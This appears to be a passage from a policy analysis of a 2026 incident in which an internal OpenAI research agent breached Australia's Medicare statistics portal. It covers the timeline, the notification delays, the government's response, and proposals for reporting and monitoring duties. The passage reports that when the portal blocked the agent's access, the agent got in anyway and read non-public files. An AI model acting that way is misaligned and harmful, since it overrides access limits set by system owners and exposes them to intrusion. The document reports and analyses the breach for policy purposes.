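The public evidence is stronger for the Australian case than for the American ones, because the government had to release its correspondence. In November a senator's request led the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, to present almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct events to the minute. Some earlier reports date the breach to 18 June and its discovery to 11 August. Both dates are a day earlier than those in the table below, which uses Australian time.

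| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a flaw | 88 |
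| About 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending as part of a test. When the portal blocked its access to some information, the agent got in anyway and read non-public files. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that it obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

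For the first 54 days of its delay, OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach. It found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack in July led it to search back through what it described as billions of test and training runs. OpenAI attributed the 29 days of delay after that discovery to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

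Before it finished checking the facts, OpenAI could have told Services Australia that it had probably found a flaw and would send details later. Until it gave that warning, anyone else who discovered the same flaw could have used it.

The company then sent its warning to a mailbox meant for tips from the public. Albanese complained about this as well as the delay, and told Altman of Australia's "extreme concern". Government staff then took almost 36 hours to open the message, and nine days passed before the news had reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute. The documents show that staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to do so.

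Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the direct impact as relatively minor, and the agent's contact with three other government sites turned out to be normal use. The government nevertheless set up a taskforce and began a forensic investigation with its signals intelligence agency. The investigation would cover why the government's own systems had not detected the intrusion (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). Gallagher asked for the old portal's data to be moved to a better protected system. The breach has strengthened the government's case for introducing an AI safety law in 2027.

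Australia already had some authority because its criminal law prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and the taskforce was to consider whether anyone had broken that law. Maurice Chiodo of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk told Jose and Thomas that governments should consider enforcing such laws before writing new ones. That would be quicker, but criminal liability usually depends on intent, and OpenAI maintains that it did not intend what its models did. A civil penalty for failing to control an agent would not depend on intent.

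A reporting deadline would have helped less than the public anger about the delay suggests. If OpenAI had been legally required to notify Services Australia within 72 hours of discovering the breach, the agency would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the event. To avoid those 57 days, OpenAI would have needed monitoring that detected the agent while it was working, or the agency would have needed better monitoring of its portal.

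A deadline that starts at discovery can also discourage a company from looking for incidents. OpenAI searched its old records voluntarily, and the search led to a diplomatic complaint and a possible criminal inquiry. A developer that never searched would have met any 72-hour rule without sending any notice. A reporting duty therefore needs an accompanying duty to monitor agents and review their records at set intervals, and perhaps lighter penalties for incidents that a developer finds and reports promptly.

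For nearly eight weeks neither OpenAI nor the Australian government knew about the breach, so this was not really a case of information asymmetry. OpenAI had the records but had not read them. The government was the victim as well as the investigator and future regulator, so its taskforce has to judge a government agency's defences as well as OpenAI's conduct. An outside investigator could do that more credibly, but would need records from both OpenAI and the government.
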